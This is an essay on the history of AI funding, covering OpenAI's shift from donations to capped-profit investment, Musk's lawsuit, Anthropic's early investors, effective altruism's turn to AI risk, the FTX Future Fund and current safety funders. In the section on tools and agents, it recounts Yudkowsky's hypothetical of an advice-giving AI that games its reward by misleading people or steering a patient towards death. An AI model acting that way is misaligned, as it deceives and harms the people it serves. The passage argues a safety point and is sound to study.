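OpenAI's founders included Musk, the start-up investor Sam Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. After months of discussion, they concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI. In December 2015 they set up a nonprofit to do it and promised not to organise it for private gain. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a judge's summary of the evidence in Musk's later lawsuit, gives the most detailed account of what happened to the donations.

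OpenAI's founders announced that backers including Musk and Thiel had committed $1 billion, and said they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Most of the money never arrived, and OpenAI has since put its total donations at about $130 million.

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million. He paid $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office space up to September 2020. Legal Reader reports that Musk claims this was about 60 percent of OpenAI's early funding, which would put the early total at roughly $63 million. If so, most of the other donors' money must have come later.

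In 2017 OpenAI's founders grew worried that AGI would "ultimately require large amounts of capital", more than they could raise in donations. They considered two ways to get the money from business instead. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever seemed to favour a profit-making affiliate. Musk proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", but insisted that it remain a philanthropic project.

That September Musk threatened to stop paying unless the others firmly committed to remaining a nonprofit. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" giving them free money for a start-up. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent similar assurances. But in his private notes that autumn, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November he wrote that he couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, and that "it'd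 be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without Musk.

Musk left the board in February 2018 but kept paying for the office. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and promise them a limited profit. Under that limit, investors and staff could receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit got any of the remaining profits. The nonprofit then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company.

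Donations had paid for much of what moved to the for-profit company, but the donors received no shares. A year earlier, in March 2018, Altman had described his commercial plans to Microsoft, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether the big donors knew about them. He couldn't imagine that they had paid to gather talent so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

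### Why investors could pay more than donors

A donor who gives away $1 billion never gets it back, so even a very rich and generous person will eventually stop giving. An investor can keep paying as long as the likely profit justifies the cost. I. J. Good made a similar calculation in 1965, when he worked out how small a chance of success would justify the expense of trying to build an ultraintelligent machine.

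The same reasoning applies to Microsoft's first three investments in OpenAI. Suppose each investment would pay either the maximum allowed or nothing. If Microsoft invests *C* and the maximum is *M*, it breaks even on average when the chance of success is *C*/*M*, ignoring the years it waits for the money.

| Date | Investment | Maximum return | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 1 in 20 |
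| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 1 in 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising by 20 percent a year from 2025 | About 1 in 6 |

In 2019 an investor could think that OpenAI would probably fail and still find the terms attractive. By 2021 the terms were less generous, presumably because OpenAI had more to show, so an investor needed to be more optimistic. Microsoft also got two benefits not shown in the table. It became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing, so some of its investment would come back as payment for computing, and it won the right to sell products based on OpenAI's models.

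These three investments total $13 billion, about 340 times what Musk gave. No donor to AI research had offered anything close to that. Musk could perhaps have afforded the first $1 billion, but a donor would have had to give another $2 billion less than two years later, and then another $10 billion.

OpenAI needed capital to pay for computing. DeepMind had accepted a buyer partly for the same reason, and Musk assumed that donations would run out when he proposed relying on Tesla. This need doesn't explain every detail of the change, since OpenAI could have accepted investment without moving nearly everything out of the nonprofit, and Brockman's notes suggest that at least one founder was also thinking about his own fortune.

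In October 2025 OpenAI changed its structure again, turning its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Microsoft could exchange its capped claims for ordinary shares. In 2022 Altman had shared a plan with Microsoft to take formal control away from the nonprofit, but the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's board. The foundation holds 26 percent of the shares, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026).

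### Musk's lawsuit

Musk first sued in March 2024 and moved the case to a federal court that August. By then he had founded a rival company, xAI. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which meant OpenAI could use the money only for the purpose he gave it for. He also argued that Altman and Brockman had broken the trust and enriched themselves.

Musk sent his early gifts through YC.org, a charity that collected money for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. Later gifts came from his donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. The money in such a fund legally belongs to the charity that runs it, so in a motion to end Musk's lawsuit before trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that he had not made the cash donations he was suing over. It added that he would have no right to sue even if he had given directly.

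Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the motion in January 2026. FindLaw reproduces her reasoning. California's attorney general normally polices charities, but since 1964 the state's courts have also allowed suits by people with a special interest in a charitable trust. She cited a case in which the court let a donor sue after the University of California, Los Angeles, accepted an endowment for a professorship in heart and chest surgery and then failed to hire anyone qualified. She concluded that Musk could sue too.

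The trial began in Oakland in late April and lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer told the jury that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity", while OpenAI's lawyer said that Musk sued only after he failed to get his way and started a competitor, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. OpenAI also argued that the gifts came without conditions and that it had to restructure to compete with DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026). Musk wanted Altman off the board, an end to the for-profit structure, and damages that The Decoder puts at $134 billion.

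On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form and never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. The jury's finding was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

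The dates make the finding easy to understand. Musk was too late if the harm came before the cut-off, which The American Bazaar gives as August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim. Altman had sent him draft terms for the profit-making company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk didn't reply to either, though when the news came out he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. In September 2020 Musk publicly complained that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

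However, nothing in the evidence suggested that Altman had told him how high the profit limit was or mentioned that almost all of the nonprofit's assets had moved. A donor can know that a charity has changed without knowing how much. Anyone giving on this scale would be safer putting the conditions in writing at the start, including a right to regular information, and objecting quickly when something changes.

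### Anthropic's first investors

Dario Amodei, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on large language models, left with several colleagues to start Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety. Tallinn, who had met Amodei through MIRI, had once offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI but never put money into it. When he heard that Amodei was leaving, he got in touch immediately, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million.

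Dustin Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic. By then, he and his wife, Cari Tuna, were the largest donors to AI safety, giving through Open Philanthropy. The next big investor was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, put in $500 million. He too backed efforts to reduce the danger from AI. After FTX collapsed, its administrators raised $884 million by selling Anthropic shares in 2024 and used the money to repay customers, according to Fortune (2025).

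Those shares would have sold for many times more if the administrators had waited. In early 2023, when Google invested $300 million, Fortune (2023) reported that Anthropic might be worth about $5 billion. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. It went public that November at $1.5 trillion. The May round was more than 500 times as large as the one Tallinn had led five years earlier.

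In 2025, before Anthropic's stock market debut, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake in the company into a nonprofit that they haven't named. A spokesperson said they wanted to avoid profiting personally (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The only figure for the stake's size, $500 million, comes from *Dustin Moskovitz*, a machine-written page on Longterm Wiki, and may be unreliable.

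The transfer removed only part of the conflict of interest. The couple can no longer get richer if Anthropic's shares rise, but the nonprofit can, and it would presumably then have more to give away. Their main grant-maker, now called Coefficient Giving, also funds people who study the risks from companies like Anthropic. Even an honest grant-maker could find it awkward to pay for research that might halve the value of a related charity's assets. Selling the shares would avoid this problem but give up whatever influence came with them.

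### Does owning a share buy influence?

Tallinn has made the best-known argument for investing. By 2023 he had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, and he told Semafor that his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care". If an AI company is going to raise money anyway, an investor who worries about safety can take the place of one who doesn't. The company raises no more money than it otherwise would, but one of its owners will ask about risks.

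An early investor can also help choose who runs the company. Tallinn didn't want a seat on Anthropic's board, so he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser got the seat and held it until 2024. Early investors may also learn a company's plans well before the public does, which is useful to someone who funds safety research elsewhere.

The trouble with this argument is that an investor has the most bargaining power when his money is hardest to replace, which is also when it adds the most to the race. If Anthropic could easily have raised the $124 million from other people, Tallinn's investment added nothing to the race, but he also had little bargaining power. If Anthropic had no good alternative, he could have demanded a lot, but he would also have been helping to create a serious competitor that might otherwise have started later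 or smaller. The argument works best when the founders could get the money elsewhere but prefer an investor who shares their concerns. That may well describe Anthropic in 2021, but such an investor mostly influences people who already agree with him.

Tallinn told Semafor that he was glad to have a company focused on safety, but that he also thought, "this is proliferation". On the podcast Manifold in April 2026, he said that Hassabis had for a while hoped to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the time to make AI safer. He said this became impossible once OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others were close behind.

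This objection applies to gifts as well as shares, because OpenAI joined the race as a charity. A gift that pays for building AI can speed it up as much as an investment can. But OpenAI's gifts ran out at around $130 million, while investment kept growing. A successful company also gives its owners a reason to want the race to continue.

A financial stake in an AI company can affect what an investor is willing to say. Tallinn quoted Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to explain something to a man whose job depends on not understanding it, and applied it to people who dismiss AI risk for financial reasons. A donor who owns shares in an AI company could have the same problem. Tallinn refused the Anthropic board seat because he thought it would be a conflict of interest and would interfere with his work with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded that campaigns on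 AI risk.

Owning shares doesn't seem to have stopped Tallinn from speaking out. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Anthropic and the other AI companies he had funded did not sign it. Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed" and that, although Anthropic was the most safety-conscious company he had seen, he wasn't sure anyone should be doing such work.

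Tallinn's case is also the best evidence of how much influence a stake gives an investor, and he doesn't think it gives much. When the host of Manifold asked whether he had played a part in Anthropic's decision to hold back a powerful model called Mythos, Tallinn said he hadn't, at least not directly. He said that each stakeholder had less of a voice as the company grew, and that events moved too fast for anyone who lived elsewhere to follow. He didn't think he could make a company do something it didn't want to do.

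Anthropic's structure also limits its investors' power. A trust created in 2023, whose members are neither employees nor investors, can now choose most of the board. The trust is meant to protect the company's public mission from shareholders who care mainly about money, but it also limits the influence of those who care mainly about safety.

An early investor might still have mattered by helping the right founders get started. Tallinn praised Anthropic for holding back Mythos and hoped this would take some pressure off its competitors. If he is right, the benefit came from the people he chose to back in 2021 and had little to do with his votes as a shareholder. But nobody can tell whether that benefit outweighs the extra competition. Tallinn said it is much easier to be sure of having an effect than of whether the effect is good or bad.

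### Building AI with donations again

A few donors still want to pay for AGI research themselves. The largest commitment comes from Jed McCaleb, MIRI's first big cryptocurrency donor, who founded the nonprofit Astera Institute in 2020 with his wife, the biologist Seemay Chou. *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (McCaleb, 2026), published in February, announced more than $1 billion over ten years for AI modelled on the brain. Astera hired George from Google DeepMind to lead the work.

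McCaleb argues that companies have focused too much on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's leading language models. He thinks transformers still lack abilities that brains have, such as learning continuously and planning far ahead, and that a more brainlike system might be easier to understand and control. Astera's neuroscientists are trying to work out how brains do these things, and its AI researchers will try to build systems that do the same. QOSHE's *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), a repost of a Forbes article, reports that McCaleb has pledged another $600 million for the neuroscience.

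Dileep George, Astera's new head of AI, told Forbes that philanthropy suits the work better at this stage because start-ups must worry about their next funding round and the demonstration they need to win it. Ben Goertzel had made much the same complaint in 2010. George can avoid the problem because he has one very rich backer. He hoped to have 30 researchers by the end of the year, and Astera's commitment works out at about $100 million a year. Goertzel had wanted 33 researchers for $5 million a year.

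That is a great deal for a charity but very little compared with the $65 billion Anthropic raised in May 2026. McCaleb is betting that the field needs new ideas more than bigger computers. He could be right, but transformers have kept improving, and Tallinn said in April that he saw no sign of their stopping. If Astera finds a better design, it may also need huge amounts of computing to build a competitive system from it. It would then face the same choice OpenAI faced in 2017.

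Astera, a charity, plans to publish its research, as OpenAI did at first, but it also buys shares in companies. In 2023 it led a $200 million investment in Imbue, a start-up building AI agents, according to Threshold. The deal valued Imbue at more than $1 billion and put the charity's money into a company from which other investors hoped to profit.

Most of the new private money outside the largest companies has come from investors. Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, has raised billions for his company Safe Superintelligence, and Jeff Bezos has backed Project Prometheus on a similar scale. The AI researcher Yann LeCun raised $1 billion in the first funding round for his laboratory, AMI. Forbes described Astera, Safe Superintelligence and Project Prometheus as ventures with no clear plan to sell anything. Investors are now willing to pay for long-term AI research that once had to rely on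 donors, but they will own whatever it produces.

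## How did effective altruism change the funding?

Effective altruists treated AI risk as one cause among many and asked whether a dollar would do more good there than on malaria or farm animals. GiveWell, the best-known charity evaluator among them, at first thought it would not. It declined to recommend the Singularity Institute in 2010, and in 2012 its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, advised donors not to give to the institute. By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind and was directing part of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's fortune to AI risk. The grant-maker he led, now called Coefficient Giving, expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, about 1,500 times what the Singularity Institute spent in 2010.

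### GiveWell's doubts

In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short GiveWell blog post, Karnofsky wrote that the risks and benefits of AI were enormous and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think donating to the Institute was a strong opportunity to do good.

Readers argued in the comments that if the future of humanity was at stake, a tiny chance of helping was worth paying for. Karnofsky replied that he would pay to avert even a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the numbers. But he objected to "Pascal's Mugging", Yudkowsky's name for a trap in which somebody promises a vast reward without evidence, and the victim pays because he can't say exactly how unlikely the story is.

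Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran a much larger fund, thought the Institute's supporters could escape the trap. He compared giving to voting, which can make sense even if one vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election. He believed a lifetime of effective donations could cut the risk of human extinction by one in a billion. With about seven billion people alive, that would save an expected seven lives, a poor return on a lifetime of giving when GiveWell's recommended charities could save a life for a few thousand dollars at most. To beat those charities, the Institute needed either much better odds than Beckstead's or donors who also counted the future generations that extinction would prevent from being born.

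When Karnofsky interviewed the Institute's staff in February 2011, they weren't asking GiveWell to send them new donors. He still wanted to know whether to tell existing donors to keep giving or to stop, which he called a "hold" or a "sell", as stockbrokers do. He couldn't judge the Institute's theories, so he looked for achievements that outsiders would respect, such as patents or a commercially successful product. The staff named Thiel and Tallinn as their most impressive supporters, and Karnofsky asked to speak to Tallinn.

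Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited record of their phone call that May and their later emails. Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease who would rather search for a cure too early than do nothing. Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic ten years later, was also on the call and was sceptical. Tallinn had likened the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different from what they imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off.

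### The case against donating

A year later, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) set out his objections at length. He imagined that the Institute had built a superhuman AI, had a proof that it was friendly, and had shown the proof to 100 of the best-qualified people in the world. He thought that switching the AI on would still end in disaster more than nine times out of ten, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. His main reason was that complex plans usually fail unless people can test and correct them, and the first test of this AI would be its actual launch.

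Karnofsky also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. An "agent" would do the same calculation and then carry out the best plan itself. He saw no reason why a superhuman AI couldn't be a tool, since nearly all software worked that way, and a tool with no goals of its own would have no motive to deceive anybody. People could even use it to work out how to build a safe agent.

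His remaining objection was that the future probably wouldn't look the way the Institute expected. Specialised programs might change the world, or the study of AI itself, so much that earlier theories of friendliness became useless. He thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that the Institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out not to matter. So he expected the Institute's work to have no effect, and feared that any effect would be harmful because the work encouraged people to build agents.

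Some of Karnofsky's criticisms could have applied to any charity. The Institute published little for its size, and its staff spent much of their time on things other than AI. They seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to support this. The 2009 theft bothered him, and he had found no satisfactory public account of it. He also doubted that the Institute's famous supporters agreed with it. He had watched Thiel and Kurzweil speak at the Summits, and suspected that Thiel mainly wanted faster innovation. Thiel's later complaint that the group had turned into Luddites suggests that Karnofsky was right about him.

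Karnofsky concluded that withholding money would probably help the Institute's mission more than giving would, because it would push the staff to improve. He said donors could still support the cause by putting their money into a donor-advised fund with "existential risk" in its name and waiting for a better organisation. Donors who worried about superhuman AI had usually given to the Institute because hardly anyone else was working on the problem, which Karnofsky thought was a bad reason to support any particular charity.

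### Tools and agents

Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read a draft and largely agreed with the criticisms of how the Institute had been run. He said the other complaints were either correct or ones it had never answered clearly in writing. He and Yudkowsky later published long replies.

Yudkowsky argued that a tool would need many of the same safeguards as an agent, because a program that only offers advice still needs some way to choose what advice to give. If its designers reward it for accurate reports that lead to cheap cures, it might truthfully tell a patient that death is certain. If the patient then commits suicide, the disease is gone at no cost. If the designers reward only results that people like, the program may earn more reward by misleading people. Yudkowsky said that finding such faults before anyone builds a tool or an agent takes specialists, and that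 the Institute existed to employ them.

He also pointed out that much software, such as stability control in cars and automated trading programs, acts without waiting for a person to approve each action. Muehlhauser added that agents are powerful, so there are strong incentives to build them. Even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh might not be. Tallinn had made a similar point in 2011, saying that a trivial program could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do and then doing it.

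The argument about incentives has held up best. The chatbots of the early 2020s were close to what Karnofsky had described, since they answered questions and left it to people to act on the answers. Companies then let the same models run programs and use websites because that made them more useful. AI agents are now ordinary products. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists the rise of AI agents that write software among the reasons for hurrying.

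### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky explained his change of mind in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). A simpler objection had been behind his detailed ones. If the danger was real, he thought, some community of experts ought to be worried about it. Few were, so he thought they probably had a good counterargument that they hadn't bothered to write down, and his best guess was that it had to do with tools and agents.

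In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. They mostly weren't interested in the subject, or were afraid of looking unserious, but they didn't seem to have a counterargument. In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines might overtake people and why they would be hard to control. Karnofsky had skimmed it before it came out and thought it made much the same case as the Institute, only more carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it got a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. As far as Karnofsky could see, none of the book's critics used his argument about tools.

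Technical progress also weakened that argument. The most exciting new systems used deep learning, in which a large network picks up patterns from data, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. People could not easily follow such a network's reasoning, so they might not be able to check a tool's advice. Reinforcement learning seemed likely to make agents easier to build than tools.

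Karnofsky now believed that no field had the relevant expertise, because the problem mixed technical and social questions and didn't belong to any branch of computer science. The people who had thought about it hardest were Bostrom and the staff of the Institute, by then renamed MIRI.

This was a reasonable but limited way to change his mind. Finding that experts have no good reply to an argument removes one reason to reject it, but doesn't show that the argument is right, because they might not have thought about it enough to find the flaw. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, the published summary, Karnofsky said he wasn't certain he had been right to change his views and still sympathised with people who held his old ones. He had also come to trust effective altruists more in general, so his trust in the community that had raised the alarm was one of his reasons for believing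 it.

### Musk's $10 million

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought together AI researchers and people worried about the technology in Puerto Rico. An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Reports from the meeting convinced Karnofsky that the hidden counterargument he had imagined did not exist, though he did not read the letter as an endorsement of Bostrom's book. Later that month Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research grants.

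Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July FLI chose 37 of them to share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy supplied $1.2 million of this after studying the applications. The largest grant, $1.5 million, was for a research centre that Bostrom would lead at Oxford and Cambridge. MIRI got $250,000. FLI made a second round of grants in 2018, worth about $2 million.

Musk's gift was more than six times as large as everything Thiel gave the Singularity Institute, but the bigger change was that most of the money went to university researchers. They had laboratories and students, and could take up the subject without giving up an academic career. Many worked on problems much closer to existing AI than a superhuman mind that rewrites its own code was. This brought in people MIRI had never managed to attract, though a donor who cared only about the singularity might have thought it a diversion.

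The gift almost discouraged Open Philanthropy from funding the field. Karnofsky wondered whether Musk and others had now given the field enough attention that it no longer needed his help. He decided that it still did, partly because he had come to expect powerful AI sooner.

### Comparing causes

Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, announced in 2016 that the subject would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year. He judged it by the three criteria that the organisation used for every cause. They were importance, which effective altruists also call scale, neglectedness and tractability. Effective altruists often write them as a multiplication:

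good done by one more dollar = (good done by solving 1 percent more of the problem) × (percentage of the problem solved by 1 percent more money) × (percentage by which one more dollar increases the money)

The terms stand for scale, tractability and neglect, in that order. If each doubling of the money solves the same share of a problem, a dollar does ten times as much good in a neglected field with $10 million as in an equally important field with $100 million. Nobody can measure the first two terms for AI risk with any precision, so the formula is mostly useful for identifying what people disagree about.

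Three of the premises in Yudkowsky's old argument (leverage, neglect and feasibility) look much like these criteria, but he had applied them to a single project he had already planned. Open Philanthropy compared AI risk with other causes, such as pandemics and farm animal welfare, and looked for people to fund only after it had chosen a cause. It could conclude that a problem was important without accepting any one organisation's solution, and could support groups that disagreed. If one group failed, the reasons for funding the cause would still hold.

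Funders who compared causes this way could also stop funding the research. If other donors filled the gap, or if the work turned out to be hopeless, then by the same reasoning they would give their money elsewhere. Someone who believed that the singularity would settle the fate of everything else could hardly move on to another cause.

### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell Labs, which Karnofsky and his colleagues started in 2011 to look beyond charities with proven results. It spent several years choosing causes before it gave much away. Open Philanthropy (2017) reported giving just over $100 million in 2016 across all causes, excluding gifts to GiveWell's top charities. In August 2016 it gave $5.6 million to start a centre for AI safety research under Russell at the University of California, Berkeley.

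The next grants were larger, and MIRI's were small by comparison. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists $30 million for OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million over five years for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group that began work in 2019. The OpenAI grant, spread over three years, came to almost a quarter of all the donations OpenAI says it raised. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement, and Open Philanthropy said it expected the partnership to matter more than the money. It was using a donation to buy influence, as Tallinn later tried to do with shares, over an organization that was itself trying to build AGI and would later become a company.

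AI safety received a fairly small part of the money at first. Longterm Wiki cites an outside analysis that counted about $336 million in AI safety grants up to 2024, or 12 percent of the $2.8 billion in grants it found overall. The share has since risen quickly. By its own figures, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

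Coefficient Giving took its present name in November 2025 to show that it worked for several donors. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed more than $200 million that year from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Pollard reports that it has directed more than $8 billion across all its causes since 2014. If it reaches $1 billion for AI safety this year, the figures above suggest that AI will account for roughly a fifth of the total, with most of that money committed since the start of 2025. This estimate is rough because the outside analysis covered published grants and may have missed some.

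Individual grants have also grown. The largest, $160 million, went in 2026 to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. That was nearly as much as Coefficient had committed to the whole field in 2024. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be working against their users, was to get more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient says it is moving quickly because it thinks extremely powerful AI may be only a few years away, and because it wants organisations to be ready for a possible wave of new donors, many of them likely to have made their money in AI.

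### Why people stopped saying "singularity"

The word "singularity" became less common as the money grew. MIRI dropped it from its name in 2013, and the *Timeline of AI safety* describes the field separating from transhumanism over the following decade. According to the timeline, Thiel apparently last gave money in this area in 2015.

Part of the reason was embarrassment. Karnofsky recalled that a wide range of people he spoke to thought MIRI's ideas "wacky" and "silly", and that some AI researchers avoided the subject for fear of seeming unserious. The word "singularity" suggested Kurzweil's predicted dates and the hope of living forever, but a professor could work on "AI safety" without believing in either. In 2016 Amodei and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discussed problems such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase. They meant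 the problems to be relevant to much more powerful machines too, but other researchers could work on them without accepting that.

Comparing causes also required a different term from "singularity". A singularity might be wonderful or terrible, so it is hard to compare with malaria, whereas a risk has, at least in principle, a probability and a severity. In 2002, Bostrom had defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. The term put AI in the same category as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so donors could compare which most needed money.

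Not all funders accepted Bostrom's term. In a recorded conversation (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014), Karnofsky said he preferred "global catastrophic risks" and did not like to draw a very sharp line around the ones that could end humanity. He argued that a disaster that killed a billion people would be worth preventing even if the survivors recovered, and that nobody could be sure in advance that they would.

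The new words also changed what donors seemed to be paying for. Donors to the Singularity Institute in 2001 were helping to create a superhuman mind, with all the good it might do, while donors to AI safety are paying to prevent a disaster, a description that mostly leaves out the benefits of AI. That suited effective altruists well enough, since companies were already being paid to pursue those benefits, but it left little to attract a donor like Thiel.

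### Buterin's gift

The largest single gift of this period had very little to do with comparing causes. In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke, sent Vitalik Buterin about half of all their coins without asking him. He destroyed most of them and gave much of the rest to charity. FLI's share was worth about $665 million when it arrived. According to the outside count, that was almost twice what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by the end of 2024.

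FLI probably got less than that when it sold the coins, because selling so many at once pushes down the price. It was still a very large sum for an organisation that had become known for distributing $10 million. That July, FLI announced a $25 million programme of research grants and fellowships, and it kept the rest for later work, including political campaigns. The gift also meant that FLI didn't need Open Philanthropy's approval, so it could publish its 2023 letter calling for a pause whether or not other funders thought this wise.

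### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried was the first very rich donor to come out of effective altruism itself. He had gone into finance to earn money to give away, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, made him a multibillionaire. In February 2022 his foundation opened the FTX Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects, with AI and pandemics among its main focus areas. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. Beckstead, who had argued with Karnofsky about Pascal's Mugging twelve years earlier, ran the fund. He had previously spent several years at Open Philanthropy.

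The fund moved fast. By the end of June it had made more than 260 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and by September it had committed more than $160 million. It gave over a hundred outsiders budgets from which to recommend grants, which brought in many small projects that the staff would not have found. It also offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its estimates of the danger from AI. Karnofsky had been looking for a good counterargument for years.

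In early November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which couldn't pay them because Bankman-Fried had let his trading firm use their deposits. On 10 November Beckstead and the fund's other staff resigned, along with its adviser William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. They said the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

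It is unclear how much of the $160 million the fund paid out. People who had left jobs or hired staff because they had been promised a grant suddenly had no money. Those who had already been paid could lose their grants too, because American bankruptcy law allows administrators to recover gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it failed, even from recipients who did nothing wrong. A charity might have to repay a grant it had already spent.

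FTX's new managers asked recipients to return the money voluntarily and reserved the right to sue. The Alignment Research Center, a small AI safety organisation, said it would return $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several effective altruist projects, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, all they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. In 2023 the managers asked a court to order the Center for AI Safety to hand over records concerning $6.5 million.

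Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost their grants, but it couldn't replace the whole fund. It paused most new commitments to projects about the long-term future, then set a higher standard for them. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) reports that effective altruist funding for the long-term future, including AI safety, was 13 percent lower in 2024 than in 2022. The data leave out many grant-makers who support similar charities, so part of the fall may depend on which funders are counted as effective altruists.

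A charity director told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Many of Coefficient Giving's main grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source, such as Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Coefficient points out that this limit can work like a matching grant. If a charity will take no more than half its budget from the foundation, each dollar from another donor allows it to accept one more from the foundation. The Singularity Institute's small donors once had a similar effect because of the public support test.

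### How much money there is now

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, by McAleese, cites a 2017 estimate by the Centre for Effective Altruism that the world spent about $9 million a year on AI safety. That figure can't have included much of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, which came to $10 million a year. Most of OpenAI's work was on building AI, so leaving the grant out was probably right, but the total depends heavily on such choices.

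The best recent list by funder is the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), compiled mid-year. Many of its figures are guesses based on public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Published grants from two of its funds; its own figure for 2025 is $351 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Mostly grants it recommends to wealthy donors; the 2026 figure doubles the first half of the year |
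| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | An estimate based on $130 million in grants so far |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | The 2026 figure comes from a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Mostly Tallinn's money; seems to include other causes |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | A new fund, with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
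| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Grants for academic research on AI safety |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | Grants through a public website, many chosen by regranters |
| BlueDot Impact | None | $4 million | Small, fast grants to people and new projects |

Two smaller funds add perhaps $13 million a year. With Coefficient's own figure instead of the higher one, the total for 2025 is a little over $500 million, and the forecasts for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion. These totals include some money twice because the funders also give to one another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's row is probably too high as well. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the fund's 89 grantees by subject and attributes about 86 percent of the $34 million, or $29 million, to AI.

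By these figures, Coefficient supplied about 70 percent of the money in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026. The field is becoming less dependent on Coefficient, but that conclusion relies largely on a forecast for Longview and on the arrival of the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is mostly shares in an AI company.
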